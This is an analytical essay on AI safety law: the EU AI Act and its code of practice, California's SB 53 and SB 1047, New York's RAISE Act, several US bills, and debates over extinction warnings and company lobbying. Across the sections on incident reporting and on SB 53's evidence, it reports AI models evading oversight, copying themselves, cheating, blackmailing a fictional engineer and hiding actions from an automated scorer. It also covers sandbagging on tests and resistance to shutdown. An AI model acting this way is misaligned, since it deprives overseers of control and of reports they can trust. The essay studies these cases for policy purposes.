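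In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It warned of substantial risks from both deliberate misuse and accidental failures of control. The declaration imposed no duties, but some of its wording soon reappeared in the EU's AI Act, which is binding. *Recital 110*, one of the opening paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, repeats the declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and attributes the concern to "international approaches". It also mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves".

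### Rules that governments have adopted

The Act's binding duties don't mention machine goals. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires a company to test its model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. A systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely enough to have a significant impact on the EU. The European Commission presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review.

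The argument about misaligned machines is much more visible in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part, lists four risks that every signatory must examine. Three are mainly about how people could use a model to help with attacks using weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, in which humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code's list of possible causes includes deception, self-improvement, self-replication, "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour".

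This list closely resembles the five instrumental goals that Bostrom named in 2012. Resistance to goal modification protects a model's final goal from change, self-improvement brings better reasoning, and power-seeking brings resources. Copying itself helps a model survive by making it harder to destroy. The code also includes models that create or improve other AI systems by themselves, a rough counterpart to Bostrom's goal of better technology.

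Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must work out how the model might cause each of the four risks on the list, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too. The independent experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

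California was the first American state to adopt something similar. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

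- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human supervision;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A threshold of 50 casualties is far below extinction, so a legislator could vote for the law without believing that AI might kill everyone. A court could also count casualties to determine whether the threshold had been met.

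New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which has the same definition of catastrophic risk. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) describes a ban in the first version on deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk. The final text has no such ban. A large developer does need a current disclosure statement on file to operate in New York, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

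### Bills before Congress

The federal bills differ much more from one another. Roll Call reported in September 2026 that the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of incidents, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that the bill would add "a little more process". A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran would require powerful frontier models to have a kill switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

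The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is closer to California's law. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, including information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Trahan said it would put the Commerce Department in charge of AI safety, in public view, instead of leaving the subject to national security agencies. The sponsors revised the bill in November. The September version would have overridden state laws on AI development, which could have suspended some of the duties that California and New York had just created.

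Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the most drastic bill on 23 September. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (Global News, 2026) compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

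The table sets out who would have to do what under each of these laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Who must act | Main duty | When it applies | Who runs or enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission |
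| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | Model above 10²⁶ operations; a "large" developer has revenue above $500 million | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with faster reporting and a disclosure statement | As in California | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
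| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Test for dangerous incidents, including loss of control | The system is advanced AI | Energy Department |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Developers of powerful frontier models | Provide a kill switch | The model is a powerful frontier model | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act (September version) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework | The developer is large | Commerce Department |
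| Sanders–Casar bill | Anyone developing AI | Do not build superintelligence | The system would be superintelligent | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The trigger in the Sanders–Casar bill is the hardest to apply. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence describes how a finished machine performs, but an official enforcing a ban would need a test to use before anyone builds the machine, such as a limit on computing power or a score on particular tasks.

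Senators also discussed a looser "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty doesn't depend on any particular theory of how AI becomes dangerous, though somebody would have to decide which steps were reasonable.

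### Duties that make sense only if machines can misbehave

Most of the duties in these laws and bills would make sense even if the argument about misaligned machines were wrong and the only serious danger were people who misuse AI. Companies should still check whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, keep thieves from stealing the model, report serious accidents and publish their safety plans. Governments could justify protection for whistleblowers on the same grounds.

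A few duties would lose most of their purpose if misaligned AI were not a concern. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and normally to send the state a summary every three months. A company's employees can misuse a model too, but the reference to oversight matters mainly if the model itself might act against the people running it. The EU code also requires testers to minimise the risk of a model deceiving them, which the European Commission (2025) defines to include detecting a test and deliberately doing badly. This requirement also mainly addresses misalignment, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no use for a model that hides its skills.

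Other duties serve both purposes. The EU code's definition of "insider threats" covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out of secure storage. A company may use much the same security measures against all three, although a model that runs on the company's own computers is already inside some of them. California's clause on unsupervised crime covers both an agent that steals because its owner told it to and one that steals to get more steel for paperclips.

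A kill switch is harder to classify as a response to misuse or to misalignment. A developer can often stop someone from misusing a model by closing their account, so a switch for the whole model is more useful when the model itself is the problem. But an official might also want to shut down a model that thousands of criminals were using at once. The Hawley–Blumenthal tests would be worth running to address misuse, even if they left out loss of control.

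The ban on superintelligence seems to rely most on the fear of machines escaping human control, but it too could be defended as a way to prevent misuse. Governments restrict nuclear weapons, which have no goals, because of what people would do with them. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could give its owner enormous power, as Bostrom warned in 2003.

California's legislators treated loss of control as a kind of malfunction, so they did not need to accept any theory about final goals. The law's opening findings refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control as an example. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for members, puts loss of control in the same category as biased answers and false information. This approach makes loss of control easier to legislate on, since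 governments have long experience with faulty products. But it may also make legislators more likely to overlook what is distinctive about the coffee robot, which is working exactly as designed when it disables its switch.

### Would an incident report catch the paperclip machine?

Incident reporting is a good duty to compare with the thought experiments, because the laws define fairly precisely what a company must report. California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It includes any harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make the model work) if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk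 and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

The EU code gives a company two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The five-day category explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A company therefore has less time to report this than a death, presumably because the model could do further damage in the meantime.

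The two sets of rules would treat some simple cases quite differently:

| Event | Reportable in California and New York? | Reportable under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| A model falsifies its logs so that engineers won't notice it buying computing power. Nobody is hurt. | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Only if it is a serious security breach or causes another listed harm |
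| A model copies itself to an outside server. Nobody is hurt. | No, unless it also deceived its developer in a dangerous way | Yes, within five days |
| An agent openly ignores three orders to stop, so staff cut the power. Nobody is hurt. | No | Probably not, unless it did serious damage |
| An agent that nobody can stop injures a worker. | Yes | Yes, if the injury is serious |

A fully capable paperclip machine would defeat all these rules. The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of the model's part in it, and a machine that hid its plans until nobody could stop it would leave the company unable to report in time. A machine less skilled at hiding its plans might be caught. The first row of the table describes a runaway maximiser at this early stage, when it already deceives its owners but isn't yet good at it. The American rule on deception would require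 a report then, when it could do the most good.

The same rules don't cover milder failures that the thought experiments also predict. The agent in the third row resembles Russell's coffee robot, and its behaviour is loss of control in the ordinary sense. But because it acted openly and hurt nobody, its developer wouldn't have to report the episode. Wiener's bottle factory wouldn't be reportable either, unless its owner's losses were very large.

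California's rule was once broader. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one of several amendments made to satisfy opponents limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, an issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter*, describes reporting as a way to let governments intervene before incidents escalate into catastrophes. That is harder if the state first hears of a loss of control after somebody has been injured. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring companies to include relevant patterns of near misses in their later reports, but companies file those reports only after a serious incident.

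Reporting deadlines also affect whether officials learn of an incident while it is still happening. If a company noticed a five-day episode like the Hugging Face attack as it began and had a duty to report it, New York's 72-hour limit would expire while the agents were still active, the EU's five-day limit at about the time they finished, and California's 15-day limit ten days after that. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a break-in at a software company usually doesn't. A late report can still help officials and other companies prepare for the next incident.

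California's rule may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers could argue about whether hiding actions from an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer. The attack also happened during a test, though the test was meant to measure ability, not to provoke deception. The EU code fits better because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and a company could try to rely on that exception.

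### How the charge of speculation changed California's law

California's legislature had passed a much tougher bill in 2024, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It came from Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, a developer would have needed safety protocols before it began training, including the ability to shut down the whole system. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it would have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have overseen the rules.

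Even a sympathetic description of the bill invited the charge that it was speculative. According to a 2024 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophes from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The analysis quoted current and former OpenAI employees who had warned that companies had financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. Opponents replied that the state was regulating imaginary dangers. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, made the distraction claim against the bill, complaining that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes.

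In his veto message of September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with Senator Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he wanted rules based on "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected to a threshold based on size, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and because the bill did not account for whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data.

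His two demands are difficult to satisfy together. Evidence of catastrophic loss of control is scarce until there has been a catastrophe, or at least a serious warning. The Assembly committee's later analysis calls this an "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an international report on AI safety. Rules made too early may be useless, and rules made after the evidence arrives may be too late. (A veto message is also a political document. SB 1047 had powerful opponents in the technology industry, so the evidence may not have been what decided the matter.)

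Newsom then appointed a working group, whose report became the basis for SB 53, and signed that bill exactly a year after the veto. The 2025 committee analysis contains the kind of evidence that supporters had lacked. It describes a model that tried to copy itself over its replacement, models that cheated at chess, and Claude's blackmail of a fictional engineer. The committee's staff conceded that these behaviours came from research settings and that the "body of evidence" was small, though growing. Legislators could cite the blackmail experiment as a reason for the law, but a company that reproduced the result would not have to report it, because the law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it.

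SB 53 still covers loss of control, despite the charge that the risk is speculative, but it leaves out most of the duties to prevent it that were in SB 1047. Companies must explain how they handle the risk, but they don't need a shutdown capability or an outside audit, and nobody has the power to stop an unreasonably dangerous release. The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model had cost $100 million to train could have paid up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. Lieu and Moran's kill switch would introduce at the federal level the shutdown requirement that California dropped.

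### Shared words and evidence of influence

Similar wording isn't enough to show that the thought experiments influenced these laws. The EU, California and New York all define AI as something that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". The phrase comes from a general definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, which covers spam filters as well as superintelligence. A reader of Yudkowsky could mistake "implicit" for a reference to goals that emerge in training.

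Counting laws can also exaggerate the argument's influence. A legal commentary on JD Supra says that Hochul and New York's legislative leaders used California's law as their framework, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that text similar to California's replaced much of the original bill. The two states' definitions of loss of control should therefore count as a single piece of evidence. New York's legislators also kept loss of control in the definitions but left it out of their findings about why the law was necessary.

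The best evidence comes from the people who drafted and explained the laws. According to the Assembly committee, SB 53 draws on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report. The committee justifies the rules on internal use by quoting that report's warning that sufficiently capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors to achieve their objectives", including ways around oversight. This is the reasoning of instrumental convergence. Senator Wiener's press release, published by the California State Senate, lists "loss of model control" as a reportable incident alongside weapons and major cyberattacks. Neither the press release nor the committee credits the paperclip machine.

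The committee's analysis does use another imagined case, Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom fetches so much water that it floods the workshop. The analysis compares the boat-racing program to this story to explain loss of control, then warns that similar misalignment in critical roles "could prove catastrophic". The passage moves from a video game to catastrophe without the steps about power and human resistance that Thorstad finds missing from the general argument. A footnote on when human-level AI might arrive also cites *AI 2027*, so legislators had at least one fable and one scenario in front of them when they considered the bill.

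But the fable doesn't match the most distinctive part of SB 53, its rule on deception. The broom is obedient and hides nothing, so it illustrates a misspecified objective, as the popular reading of the paperclip story does. The rule addresses a machine that works against its developer, which is closer to Yudkowsky's reading. The committee's evidence for that danger comes from experiments, and the fable only makes the general idea of misalignment easier to grasp.

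People who take the argument seriously also helped write the rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction and later chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised that statement, was a sponsor of SB 1047. The argument therefore probably influenced both the code and the bill, though Bengio and the Center also worry about misuse, and other drafters had other reasons.

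The thought experiments may have had most of their influence earlier, when researchers were deciding what to test. A researcher who had never heard of instrumental convergence would have had less reason to check whether a model resists replacement or plays down its abilities. Without such experiments, the committee would have had little evidence to cite beyond chatbots' mistakes and the example of a boat in a video game. Interviews with the researchers and comparisons of early drafts could test this explanation. It is least needed for the rules on cheating and badly chosen targets, because engineers kept running into those problems whether or not they had read any philosophy.

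## Do the scenarios favour the wrong remedies, or the companies?

Someone can accept that misaligned AI is dangerous and still think the usual thought experiments point to the wrong rules. If the danger is one all-powerful machine, the natural remedies are to ban it, license the companies that might build it, or put a single authority in charge. Many critics would rather governments regulate particular uses of AI and make society better able to absorb harm and recover from it. Some also suspect that extinction warnings benefit the companies that issue them, by advertising their products and leading to rules that suit them.

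### Licences, resilience and rules for particular uses

An early version of the complaint about remedies appeared in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. O'Shaughnessy warned that fear of superintelligence could be used to justify measures with serious drawbacks, such as a proposal to make companies get a government licence before training an advanced model. Large companies could cope with that more easily than small businesses and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use. O'Shaughnessy also thought the fear would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, which leave out the groups that know most about civil rights.

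Some of O'Shaughnessy's case has dated. O'Shaughnessy doubted that rapid improvement would continue, and argued that people were still responsible for the discoveries credited to AI. That is harder to maintain after Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Licences would burden small developers however capable AI became, but whether that burden is justified depends on the forecast. The United States never introduced the licences, and the laws that California and New York adopted mostly require companies to publish plans and report incidents.

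*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) similarly argues that talk of existential risk persuades lawmakers because it fits decades of science fiction, and then leads to "needlessly complicated regulatory regimes". The essay doesn't name a needlessly complicated rule, so the charge is hard to check. It is more convincing when it argues that people discuss laws to stop superhuman AI from controlling society but avoid discussing how AI companies might do the same, because that sounds political. Salvaggio also worries that people who expect superhuman AI within a decade will trust today's unreliable systems with work they can't do.

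The fullest alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread because people and organisations had to adapt. On this view, there is time to learn from mistakes, and governments should support many overlapping defences, such as better software security, whistleblower protection and reports of AI failures, rather than try to restrict powerful models to a few trusted companies. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce because training gets cheaper every year, and that restrictions make everyone depend on the few remaining companies, so one failure can affect the whole system.

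Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip case by arguing that nobody would put a machine in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable at smaller tasks, and that a machine that took its orders absurdly literally would fail long before then. This is a good answer to the popular reading of the story, but a weaker one to the case of a machine that behaves well on small tasks and differently on large ones. They also assume that machines have only the power people give them, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in.

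*AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), by Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further and rejects the scenarios' premises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at nearly all mental work. Mueller thinks the fear of it rests on three mistakes: that a machine's intelligence can be unlimited in scope, that machines will develop goals and a will to survive of their own, and that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power over the physical world. He favours separate rules for separate uses, so that medical regulators oversee medical AI and copyright law covers training data.

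The third of these is a real weakness in the argument for existential risk, because intelligence alone does not give a machine factories or an army. The second is a less serious one. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even without a will to survive, because it can't finish its task when it is off. Rules for separate uses also don't fully cover general-purpose agents. It isn't obvious, for instance, which industry's regulator should have been watching the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

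*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) connects the remedies to the stories more explicitly. It compares manifestos from MIRI, DAIR and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to speed up. It argues that each manifesto treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its author's preferred solution. For MIRI, that solution is centralised global control, with an international "off switch" for superintelligence development. Oldenburg and Papyshev would have governments run small trials, record what goes wrong, compensate the people harmed and keep revising the rules.

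One text from each camp is weak evidence about the camps. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations that work on existential risk, and a text by Stuart Russell or the drafters of the EU code would have given a different picture. Oldenburg and Papyshev also acknowledge that they don't explain how such stories reach policymakers. So the paper shows that one version of the extinction story accompanies a proposal for centralised control, but not that the story leads governments to choose such control. The paper describes Britain's AI Security Institute as working on both loss of control and harms that people can already observe, which suggests that a government can take the story seriously without adopting MIRI's remedy.

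### When recovery is not possible

The main reply to all these critics is that resilience may fail against a capable adversary. Suppose a company has three defences, each of which stops 90% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. When that action is an accident, staff can repair the damage and close the gap, but a capable agent can search for an action that gets through and keep using it until somebody notices. The defences may also fail together if they all rely on the same monitoring program, and then closer to one dangerous action in ten gets through. Resilience also requires that people are still able to recover afterwards, which people worried about existential risk doubt.

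Oldenburg and Papyshev take this objection seriously and offer nuclear power as a counterexample. The US regulator revised its rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima, while also modelling disasters that had not happened. They concede that the comparison may not hold, because a society that permanently lost control of AI would have no second chance. The example also supports their argument less well than they suggest, because US reactors need a licence to operate. Nuclear regulation therefore combines learning from failure with the kind of prior approval that critics of the extinction story dislike.

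Invented figures show how much the choice depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose a licensing scheme costs the economy $20 billion a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If that chance is 1%, the scheme saves an average of $10 billion a year, which is less than it costs. At 2% it breaks even, and at 5% it saves $50 billion. Two ministers who agree about everything licences do could therefore still disagree about whether to adopt them. The calculation leaves out Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, that concentrating AI in a few companies could itself make a disaster more likely.

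Some measures would help if one view is right and do harm if the other is. Narayanan and Kapoor favour publishing powerful models openly because it spreads power and lets defenders use the same tools as attackers, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A published model can't be recalled. A government has to take a position on open publication without knowing which view is right.

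Many other measures are worth having whichever view is right. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who worked on *AI 2027*. The two sides disagree about almost everything to do with the speed of AI progress, but they agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting would be beneficial. Legislators have also found these duties the easiest to pass, so the dispute between the two views matters less to today's rules than the argument over licences suggests.

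### Catastrophe without a runaway maximiser

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. In the familiar, decisive kind, a superintelligent system takes over. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure software, mass surveillance and economic disruption compound one another and weaken institutions over years, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that its damage comes from many emissions that each do little harm.

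On Kasirzadeh's account, present harms can be the early stage of an existential catastrophe, so the two are harder to separate, and the remedy changes too. An authority that watches a few frontier developers might miss the danger completely, because it comes from interactions among many ordinary systems. Governments would need to monitor several sectors at once and look for connections between them.

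*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes a different route. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Kulveit and his colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Each decision to replace a person could be sensible and legal, yet the people replaced could end up unable to reverse the overall result.

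Their remedies include measuring how much economic and political activity AI controls, keeping people involved in certain decisions, taxing income that AI earns, and strengthening democratic institutions. Testing whether a model resists shutdown would not help much, because the systems might all be perfectly obedient. California's incident reports would not help much either, because nobody dies in a single incident. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* similarly argues that AI could irreversibly damage liberal democracy just by speeding up the concentration of capital, even while working as intended and making people materially better off.

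These accounts are in one respect harder to turn into law than the paperclip story, because they offer no obvious moment for an official to act. They are also difficult to refute, since their defenders can always say that a slow process is still at an early stage. But they count strongly against the idea that concern about existential risk must lead to rules about one rogue machine. They justify the critics' favourite remedies, such as competition policy and labour rights, on grounds that someone worried about extinction can accept.

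### An agent that can buy computing power

The views are easier to compare on a single case. In this example, a company deploys agents that can rent computing power with the company's money to finish long tasks faster. The table applies each view's general principles to this case, so the details are inferences.

| View | Main worry | Likely rule |
|---|---|---|
| One all-powerful agent | An agent acquires so much computing power that nobody can stop it | Government approval before deployment, a hard limit on purchases, and a ban above some level of capability |
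| AI as normal technology | Accidents, fraud and security holes, made worse if everyone depends on one supplier | Spending controls, records of purchases, incident reports and liability, with no limit on who may build similar agents |
| Mueller's rules for particular uses | The owner harms somebody by means of the agent | Existing law on contracts, payments and computer crime |
| Oldenburg and Papyshev's trial and revision | Harms that nobody predicted | A small trial, a public record of failures, and a way to complain and be compensated |
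| Accumulative risk | Many companies' agents put pressure on markets, security and electricity supplies at once | Reports to a body that adds up the effects across companies |
| Gradual disempowerment | Machines increasingly trade with machines, and people lose their influence | Human approval of large purchases, a tax on what the agents earn, and published figures on how much spending AI controls |

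Supporters of several of these views would accept a spending limit, but they would disagree about where to set it. If each company may let its agents spend $10,000 a day, no single agent is likely to build a supercomputer, but the agents of 50,000 such companies can together spend $500 million a day. Someone worried about one runaway agent might accept the company limit, while someone worried about accumulated effects would want to know the total.

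The views differ most on what should happen before anything has gone wrong. Mueller would let the company proceed and hold it responsible, whereas someone who fears a runaway maximiser would want proof of safety first. The thought experiments do help in one way, by pointing officials to risks they might otherwise miss. An official who knew only about fraud might require an agent to get permission for each payment and stop there. The coffee robot gives the official a reason to ask whether the agent could rent extra computers to keep running after someone switched it off.

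### Do extinction warnings advertise the product?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The September 2026 warnings brought the term back. Serazio argued in Fortune (*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026) that companies which need enormous investment must appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history. Warning that a machine could end civilisation also implies that it can do routine office work. Serazio thinks the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it, and accepts that the risks may be real. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* had already pointed out that companies such as Anthropic regularly warn of danger and then raise tens of billions of dollars.

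Serazio's own study of more than 70 recent AI commercials gives a reason for doubt, because it found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In their advertising, companies offer to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter, and apparently don't mention extinction. This is decent evidence that they don't expect fear to win over customers. Investors might still be impressed by a warning that frightens everyone else, but the investment that followed the warnings doesn't show that they were, because the products were also improving quickly.

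Richard Seymour makes a harsher version of the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say. In his account, belief in the danger lets people at AI companies justify their work, because they can say that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. This plausibly explains why somebody would keep building a machine they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. It also means that sincerity is no defence against the charge, since a sincere warning can attract money just as well as a cynical one.

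Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. On this view, researchers who speak of a model's goals are describing a regular pattern in its output, and they are wrong to treat that pattern as a cause that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation. This is a useful warning about vocabulary, but it doesn't remove the danger. A thermostat can turn on a boiler without having an inner life, and Hugging Face would have needed the same defences against the agents that attacked it whether or not their behaviour counted as pursuing goals.

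Ball's Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. According to Ball, journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best. Ball is right to object to this assumption, since an engineer's 10% estimate is still a guess, and training models for a living doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse.

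But the story is older than the industry that supposedly imposed it. Norbert Wiener told it in 1960, when he had no AI company to promote, and Bostrom told it in 2003 as an academic philosopher. Ball mentions Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the original justification for founding OpenAI. The story seems instead to have helped create some of these companies, which then had the money and the audience to spread it.

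Taking the story seriously does not always favour the companies either. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in Jacobin a week before Seymour's essay, treated existential risk as real and concluded that managing it would mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry.

### What the companies asked for

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their interests than what they say in interviews. If they use fear to keep out competitors, we would expect them to lobby for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If they use it to avoid supervision, we would expect them to support rules on machines that don't exist yet and oppose rules on the products they sell.

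OpenAI's record in 2023 fits both criticisms. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress that government license the most powerful models, which would have burdened smaller rivals. O'Shaughnessy notes that Altman avoided difficult questions about privacy and copyright, and said the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today". That summer the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading developers. In line with OpenAI's lobbying, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Time magazine reported in June that OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union not to treat its existing general-purpose models as high-risk.

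However, companies that gave similar warnings took opposite sides on California's SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 the following year. This split is hard to explain if all warnings are a strategy to get favourable rules.

Anthropic's reputation for supporting regulation suffered in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack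 or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

The thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble California's, but California uses them to help define the risks a company has to plan for, while the draft uses them to set what the government has to prove before it can stop anything. If an agent rented computers without permission and copied itself onto them, California would expect the company's safety framework to address that loss of control. Under the draft, officials who wanted to block the model would have to persuade a judge that mass casualties or $1 billion of damage was imminent, which might be impossible until very late.

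*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would have outside evaluators examine the companies, but the draft sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would require a judge to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but it doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model available. It would override state laws on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act would, and it would never let the Commerce Department decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim thinks some parts of the draft are better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on security and on AI that automates AI research.

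The draft is strong evidence that Anthropic's lobbying protects Anthropic, but weak evidence that the company uses fear to burden its competitors. A company with that aim would be unlikely to leave even the evaluators unlicensed. Hashim suggests instead that Anthropic wanted to limit what officials could do to it because the executive branch had targeted it. A company could have that motive and still sincerely believe in the danger.

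Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and objects that a company's own draft becomes the starting point for negotiation, so it is a bad place for a compromise. Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The people who caught the problem were mostly AI safety advocates, and at least in this case, those most worried about catastrophe opposed the bill that an AI company wanted.

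### Warnings as evidence in court

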